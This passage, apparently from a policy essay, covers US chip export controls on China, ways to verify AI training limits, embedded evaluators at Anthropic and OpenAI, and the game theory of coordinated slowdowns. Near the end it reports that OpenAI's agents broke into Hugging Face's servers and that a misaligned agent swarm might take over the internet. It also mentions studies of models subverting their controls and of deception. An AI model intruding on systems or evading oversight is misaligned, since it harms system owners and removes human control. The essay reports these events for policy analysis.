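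Few of these chips arrived, because Chinese customs blocked them. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS apparently did not hold up the exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

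In August the Chinese government began to let some chips in, and ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Stan still described a customs block in mid-September, but some sales clearly went through. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, that would be some 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the allowance.

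On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. It still had American permission, but the Chinese government had been refusing most deliveries, and Nvidia's position in Washington had become much worse.

### Where the controls stand in December 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the second week of November amid questions about Megaspeed and his ties to one of its former executives. He was back in the job by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Between those dates, the Commerce Department closed a large gap in the controls that had often let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries when they could not import them.

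The new rule, issued on 16 November, requires overseas data centres to identify their customers from China and other restricted countries. Faisal reports that a data centre needs a licence once it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms with Chinese headquarters. About 760 H200s together reach that limit. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that these measures could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, although Nvidia said that orders from other customers would make up for the loss.

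Congress is close to going further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export control bills, and that Congress was likely to pass the defence bill within days. The table draws on that report and on Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

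| Bill | Main provisions | Firms most affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Gives Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences. | Nvidia, AMD |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips sent abroad. | Nvidia, AMD, cloud companies |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China. Gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. | ASML, Tokyo Electron |

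### Nvidia's argument and its critics

Huang has argued for years that the United States gains when the rest of the world builds AI on American chips. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". The argument is that if Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to catch up. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that America should always get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. He also said that the government makes the policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

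In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him.

Critics say that computing power is what Chinese AI developers lack most, so every chip sold to them shrinks the American lead. They also point to Nvidia's incentives. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of spending years "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Technopolis News cites critics who trace as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary reported $104 billion in revenue in 2025, before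 Nvidia stopped publishing that figure.

In *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman (2026) reports that Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. That may well be true, but a company with a financial reason not to suspect its customers could say the same even if it had checked them very poorly.

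The events of 2025 and 2026 don't fully support either side. China turned away most of the chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell, so more sales probably wouldn't have kept Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks the Chinese government would rather create demand for its own chip industry. But the controls may have contributed to that preference. Chinese developers have also widely got around the controls. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips that Nvidia was never allowed to sell to China, perhaps in data centres abroad.

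### Binding ASML and Tokyo Electron

The United States could not stop China from making its own advanced chips by restricting only American companies, because ASML in the Netherlands makes the most important chipmaking machines and Tokyo Electron in Japan makes many of the others. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and ASML has never sold one there. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers, which gave them good reason to want their Dutch and Japanese competitors restricted too.

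The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, which each then carried out under its own law. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. The Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. The equipment makers were not parties to the understanding, although ASML in particular lobbied over its terms.

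The United States put pressure on the two governments by claiming authority over some foreign products made with American technology, including many chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended this claim in 2024. The United States also offered an exception to its licensing for countries that adopt equivalent controls themselves. *New export controls on advanced technologies* describes this exception, which is called "implemented export controls". An allied government could therefore either license its own companies or leave the licensing to American officials.

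ASML lost the Chinese market for its best machines, but its sales of older ones there surged for a while as Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy whatever was still legal. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and more than a third in 2024. Tokyo Electron had a similar boom. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue to come from China this year. Eight months passed between the understanding and the Dutch licence requirement, which gave buyers time to stockpile heavily. A cap on chip production would have the same problem unless it took effect quickly or counted purchases made since the talks began.

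ASML also has the advantage of being the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, so the sales it gave up did not go to anyone else. The longer-term danger is that China builds a competitor.

The main dispute is now over servicing, because the machines need regular maintenance and a ban would gradually disable those already in China. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act's outright ban on servicing restricted machines, so ASML would instead need American permission. The Chinese government has denounced all three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

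In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The summary describes an effort between governments and mentions no companies. Governments would presumably still need chip companies' help, because the companies know their own suppliers far better than any ministry does.

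### Checking where a chip is

A licence says where a chip should go, and the Chip Security Act is meant to show whether it stayed there. One way to find out is to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds to come back puts the chip within

*d* = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

of the server that asked. A chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. From Shanghai, nearly 9,000 kilometres away, the reply would take almost 90 milliseconds at best. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer, provided that only the chip itself can produce the right answer.

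The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to reliably distinguish Hong Kong from neighboring Shenzhen. The checks also don't show who is renting a chip or what it is computing.

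The industry has not been consistent about whether the bill's requirements can be met. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives had told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that of course they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is Foster's account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Still, it is a good reason for a government to have its own engineers when it asks companies what is possible.

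On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free software for tracking chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no start date. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs, while Epoch AI counts about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

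The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a location check or simply a periodic audit of the buyer's premises. The blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose author claims no legal expertise, objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Chemical weapons inspectors face the same problem, but a chip is much easier to move than a chemical plant.

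Location checks could also put off the buyers that an agreement would need. When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025, they pointed to American proposals to track chips. China might accept a tracking mechanism that both sides had designed and could inspect, but probably not one that only Nvidia and the US government understood.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning the existing controls into the treaty described earlier, which he calls the Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, only countries with certified oversight of frontier AI could import advanced chips. He models it on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. He would build the agreement in four phases.

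Chip firms would do most of the work in the first three phases. They would give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A chain of custody, backed by random audits, would then hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip. Next, designers would build security features into the chips. These might include location checks, limits on how many chips a buyer can connect, or a component that slows the chip down unless it keeps receiving a signed permission. Governments would wait until the fourth phase to withhold chips from countries that refused oversight.

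He gives three reasons why this could work. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so the rules would leave almost everyone else in the industry alone. The chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the threat for long. And once some countries had accepted costly rules, they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut them.

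Belfield discusses several objections to his proposed agreement, including that it would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, that it would divide countries into those allowed to have advanced AI and those not, and that it might antagonise China. He answers the first by saying that existing controls already create the same incentives and that smuggling was small when he wrote in 2024, but this answer has become less convincing since. On China, he replies that the controls cut it off completely, while his agreement would at least offer it a way back in.

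In 2026 Chinese companies could buy American H200 chips without accepting any oversight of their AI models, because the United States asked for money and customer screening instead. A country that can buy chips on those terms has little reason to accept inspectors. But the sales showed that the United States already has the legal means to attach safety conditions to chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a licence condition about American customers' orders, and it could add one about safety as easily.

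### Whether China would bargain

Governments have already traded export controls for other things. In September 2025 the United States extended its controls to companies owned by firms on its blacklists. Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the extension for a year, as part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

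The purpose of the controls would make it harder to exchange chips for safeguards. The January rule says that the United States needs to maintain its technological superiority, and that the rule's conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. China could not satisfy that aim by behaving safely or accepting inspectors. An American government that wanted a bargain would first have to accept some Chinese progress as long as it could monitor it, and most of Congress seems to want the opposite.

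China would also have to want what the United States was offering. Its AI developers evidently want Nvidia's chips, since they rent them abroad and may have used smuggled ones, but its government has been willing to keep those chips out. Chipmaking machines would probably be a more attractive offer, because they would help China make its own chips. But supplying them would eventually remove the United States' leverage, because once China could make enough advanced chips, it would not need to keep its side of the deal in order to buy more.

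A Chinese negotiator could also reasonably doubt that a promise of access would last. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the United States restricted sales of the H20, allowed them again for a fee, approved sales of a much better chip and then closed off the rental of chips abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would make American policy steadier but less flexible, because the president could not offer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. He could still offer the H200, subject to Congress's power to block the licences.

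Nvidia would gain much from a deal that reopened the Chinese market to it, and it already has the customer records and builds the tracking tools that such a deal would need. That could make it a useful ally for negotiators, as DuPont became when it had CFC substitutes to sell. But so far Nvidia has lobbied for sales without the conditions such a deal would impose, and it will have little reason to change while other customers will buy every chip it makes.

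## Checking compliance inside private data centres and chip factories

If the United States and China traded chips for limits on AI training, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and private companies would hold most of it. Chip firms know how many AI chips exist, data-centre operators know where most of them are, and AI developers know what the chips are computing.

Two long studies examine how governments could use this knowledge. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. They assume that both governments strongly want the agreement to work, that states are closely involved in AI development, and that any cheater would have a state's resources. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues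 (2025) also plan for a state determined to hide a violation. They consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which would leave smaller users alone.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because letting inspectors into a building can often make up for missing technology. But they think the vast majority of the methods they describe still need years of research. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, though many of those solutions have yet to be built or tested. The assumption of close state involvement does not fit the United States today, where the government would first have to persuade or order private companies to let inspectors in.

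### Records, site visits and interviews

Chip firms would supply the starting count. TSMC and other manufacturers would report how many AI chips they had made, and Nvidia and other designers would report who had bought them. Inspectors could then draw up a balance:

missing chips = chips made − chips found in data centres − chips in stock or transit − chips destroyed

Inspectors could check the production figure against other companies' records. An H200, for example, carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the three firms that make this memory had delivered 60,000 more stacks than the recorded chips needed, somebody might have built 10,000 unrecorded chips. In China, the same check would need records from Huawei and its suppliers.

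Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow.

Data-centre operators would let inspectors count the chips on site and install cameras to show that none leave. Governments could start this immediately, since it requires permission rather than new technology. Operators could also hand over their electricity readings and records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. Inspectors would also need to check smaller sites, because several data centres with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

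A data centre operator often doesn't know what its customers are computing, so the AI developer would have to explain it by supplying its training code, a log of each run and the model snapshots saved during training. The developer's staff could also give interviews or report violations in confidence. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the most readily available checks, but are unsure how well they would work, because a violation that needs only a few loyal people may never be discovered. Scher and Thiergart are more confident, citing strong precedents. A Chinese engineer who exposed a violation by the state would probably face far worse than the dismissals at OpenAI.

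When a developer rents its chips, inspectors can compare its records with those of its cloud provider. For example, Anthropic's log of a training run should match the computing time that its provider billed. This check is much less useful at Google, which trains its models on its own chips and so keeps both sets of records.

### How exact the records must be

An H100 or H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose that a training run achieves 40% of this and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then contributes

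10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at that limit would need about 322 H200 chips, or one in every 2,300 of the roughly 750,000 that the United States cleared Chinese companies to buy. A register that accounted for 99.9% of those chips would still miss about 750, enough for two such runs at once.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of 750,000 chips |
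|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 322 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,200 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 | 4% |

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could be enforced with much less accurate records, but it would also permit much more capable models. Negotiators who want a strict limit have to ask chip firms and operators for near-perfect records. Record-keeping would have been a little easier with the H200s that seem to have reached China. If Nvidia sold about 80,000, a training run at the strict limit would need one in 250 of them.

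It is safer to treat the estimate as several hundred chips than as exactly 322, because it leaves out several things. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the chips' speed and halves the number needed, and newer chips are faster still. Spreading the run over distant sites would slow it down, so a cheat would need more chips. A longer run would need fewer chips, and about 80 could finish in a year. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave undeclared, would need about five years.

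The calculation also leaves out progress in training methods, which lets a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a better model each year. It covers only a single training run, so it excludes the computing a developer uses to improve the model afterwards or to run it for longer on each problem.

Genuine chip failures make it harder to account for every chip. If 1% of the 750,000 chips failed in a year, operators would scrap 7,500. A cheating operator could report working chips as broken, so inspectors would need to see the scrapped chips.

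A cheat might not need to hide any chips, because it could run the forbidden training on declared ones. The chips in a data centre with 100,000 H200s use about 70 megawatts, at 700 watts each. The 322 chips would account for 0.225 megawatts of that, so a site-wide meter with a 1% error could not reveal them. Meters on each rack would be more precise, but they would mainly show that the chips were busy. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably struggle to tell from power use alone what a chip was doing, at least if a state was trying to mislead them.

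### Checking what the chips are doing

"Compute accounting" is one way around this problem. The operator keeps a log of everything its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified time is too short for an illegal run. In the 100,000-chip data centre, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take 0.3% of the chips' time over 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for the other 99.7%. They would also have to add up the unverified time from every site, since a cheat could use a little at each.

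To verify the log, inspectors could re-run parts of it. The developer saves regular snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors pick a segment at random, start from the snapshot at its beginning, repeat the recorded steps and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the logged work is false and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. Checking *k* segments then catches the cheat with probability

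1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If someone hid a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the 100,000-chip data centre, about 32% of the log would be false, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching it by checking eight segments. With a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, only 0.3% of the log would be false, and inspectors would have to check about 930 segments for the same chance.

Re-running work also means handing over code and data. Both governments would have to trust that the computers used for this would not leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can physically guard. They also say researchers still need to work out how to detect code and data designed to fool such a test.

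Operators could instead make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips that exchange data freely within the group but can send very little data out. The restricted connection could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger volume of data that groups would have to exchange to train a model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It suits a high limit on training compute better than a low one because, by the same arithmetic as before, one isolated group could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days but would take 62 years to complete one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

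Other proposals place devices next to the chips. One kind copies the data passing between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work. A more ambitious version puts a secure processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers from both sides would have to examine the design, and operators would have to install the hardware in thousands of servers.

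Chip designers could also build the checks into the chips, which could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. Some of Nvidia's chips already offer "confidential computing", which can run approved code on data that neither party can read. An evaluator might use this to test a model without seeing its weights, and to confirm that the developer later released the same model. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. Chinese distrust of Nvidia's chips and American distrust of Huawei's would also be obstacles. Baker and colleagues propose publishing the security designs and developing ways to scan finished chips to confirm that they match the designs.

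| Check | Who would have to act | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Data-centre operators | Ready once operators admit inspectors |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Governments and AI developers | Nearly ready, but of uncertain value |
| Restricted connections between chips | Operators and makers of network equipment | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running samples of work | AI developers, and both governments to guard the computers | Needs trusted computers and better tests |
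| Devices attached to chips | Server makers, operators and engineers from both sides | One version could take under two years |
| Security features inside chips | Nvidia, Huawei and other designers | Some exist, but not secure enough against a state |

Sources for readiness: Scher and Thiergart; Baker and colleagues.

Chip firms might have a commercial reason to help. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules, and American firms could sell more.

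### The trade-off between transparency and security

States have often failed to agree on inspections even when both sides would have saved money by building fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) explains this with a trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information to attack it. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in the naval and military competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. In Iraq, UN inspectors' visits to look for banned weapons could also expose Saddam Hussein's security services, and American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on them.

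AI data centres present the same difficulty. A list of every large site and its chips would show whether a country was respecting a limit, but it would also show a rival what to sabotage or bomb. Military work may run in the same buildings as commercial work.

A company may tolerate less openness than its government would, because its rivals include firms in its own country. Revealing information that poses no danger to national security can still seriously harm its business. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company cannot publish because they are commercially sensitive. But to check a limit on training, a foreign government would need to know how much compute a developer puts into each training run.

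Inspectors could protect confidential information by checking only whether a company had complied. Just as chemical inspectors can test a sample only for banned substances, a trusted device could report that a training run had stayed below the limit without revealing how much computing power it had used. This would address the concerns of both governments and companies, but the hardware it depends on is mostly unfinished.

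Inspectors who hold companies' secrets also become targets for attackers. The evaluator METR, for example, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key for using public models in March, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An international inspectorate with access to every frontier developer would be a much more attractive target.

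### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing access to a company's staff, systems or internal data. They are the closest thing AI developers have to resident inspectors. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of these evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He called this the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down.

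METR had already tried a less intrusive arrangement with four companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved what it could disclose, published a joint report on all four.

METR's work at Anthropic went further. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could require redactions, but it gave up the power to block a report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had held that power over an earlier piece of work, which appeared in the same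 month, but did not use it.

The first large result of the new access was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's team spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

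Readers have to take much of METR's assessment of Anthropic on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions, say that redactions had occurred and explain which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

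METR could also disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, contrary to what Anthropic had reported.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies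 the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers.

| Evaluator and host | Team or period | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Much like an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
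| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Snapshots and records of one large run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | The inner workings of models | Publishes some findings as the work proceeds |

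Some of OpenAI's conditions would be awkward for an inspector. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. But Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the foundation committee that can halt a model's release.

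Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic. He considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work. Transluce itself rejects any comparison with employee-like access.

Critics doubt that even METR's position at Anthropic is much of a check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. The last objection is the most serious for an arms-control-style agreement, because a company could withdraw access just when it had something to hide. A treaty or a law could prevent that. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies also seldom make safety claims precise enough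 for anyone to verify. A limit on FLOP or on the number of chips would at least be precise enough to avoid that problem.

### What a foreign government could learn

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic refused on 4 December to provide the missing material. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that commercial sensitivity was a reason to keep the report from the public but not from the committee (Byrne, 2026).

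Britain also has testers, who depend on the companies' consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. In December a minister told Parliament that the government's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

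Chinese inspectors could expect less access than a friendly parliament gets, and American law might stop them even if a company were willing to let them in. For example, under the June export directive, a foreign inspector would have needed an exemption to look at Anthropic's newest models.

METR saw internal data on training compute, so under suitable terms it could presumably confirm to a foreign government that Anthropic's largest run had stayed below a limit, while keeping the details secret. But that government would have to trust an American nonprofit that Anthropic had chosen. Under existing treaties, states can often object to individual inspectors, but they don't choose the organisation that inspects them.

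Even an evaluator that both sides trusted could miss some training runs. METR could check every run in Anthropic's records and still miss one on chips left out of those records, or one at another American developer. The foreign government would therefore also need the chip count.

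## Agreements between rival AI developers and the antitrust problem

The leading AI developers could slow down without a treaty by agreeing among themselves to limit how fast they improve their models and letting outside evaluators check that each complied. In September 2026, the heads of several of these companies publicly endorsed something like this. But each company could gain by cheating, and competition law in the United States and Europe generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

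### Why each company is tempted to cheat

In July Axios described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better if they cooperated, but each gains by cheating, whatever the other does.

Suppose two developers decide every quarter whether to race or hold back. The table gives one developer's quarterly payoff in arbitrary units.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
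|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

If the two companies faced this choice only once, both would race and get 1 each. If they expect to face it repeatedly, each can threaten to race forever if the other ever cheats. Whether that threat deters cheating depends on δ, the weight a company gives to next quarter's payoff compared with this quarter's. A company with a δ of 0.9 values a payoff of 1 next quarter as much as 0.9 this quarter.

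A company that always holds back gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

A company that cheats gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later quarter:

5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ

so δ must be at least 0.5. Now suppose that the rival needs three quarters to discover the cheating. The cheat gets 5 three times before its payoff drops to 1, and the same steps give

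3 ≥ 5 − 4δ³

so δ³ must be at least 0.5, and δ at least 0.79. Two companies with a δ of 0.7 could keep an agreement if they caught cheating within a quarter, but not if it took them three.

The answer also depends on how much a company gains by racing alone.

| Time to detect cheating | Racing alone pays 4 | Racing alone pays 5 | Racing alone pays 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
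| Three quarters | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Six quarters | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

People who follow the industry disagree about which column is closest to the truth. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, companies would give up little by slowing down. But if AI can speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow, and racing alone might be worth far more than 5.

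The model has two identical companies, while a real agreement would need at least five and would have to keep out newcomers. It assumes the game never ends, but a company that expected to win outright within a year would have little to fear from later punishment. It leaves out honest mistakes and false accusations. Its payoffs also exclude harm to everyone else, which is the main reason for wanting restraint.

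Economists use the same arithmetic to explain how price-fixing cartels survive. A cartel also needs members who care about the future and can quickly detect cheating, so antitrust authorities are suspicious of arrangements that help competitors monitor one another.

### What Amodei proposed

Anthropic had already raised the idea of a joint slowdown in June, when its research institute wrote in an essay that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

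On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He believed that even an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk.

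His plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

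Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its rivals. He wrote that the second step needed the whole industry and that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations between competitors. Governments would have to permit these conversations but not take part in them.

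So Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators monitor it whatever its rivals did, but did not promise to slow down alone. In the model's terms, the evaluators would shorten the time it takes to detect cheating. Amodei also said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

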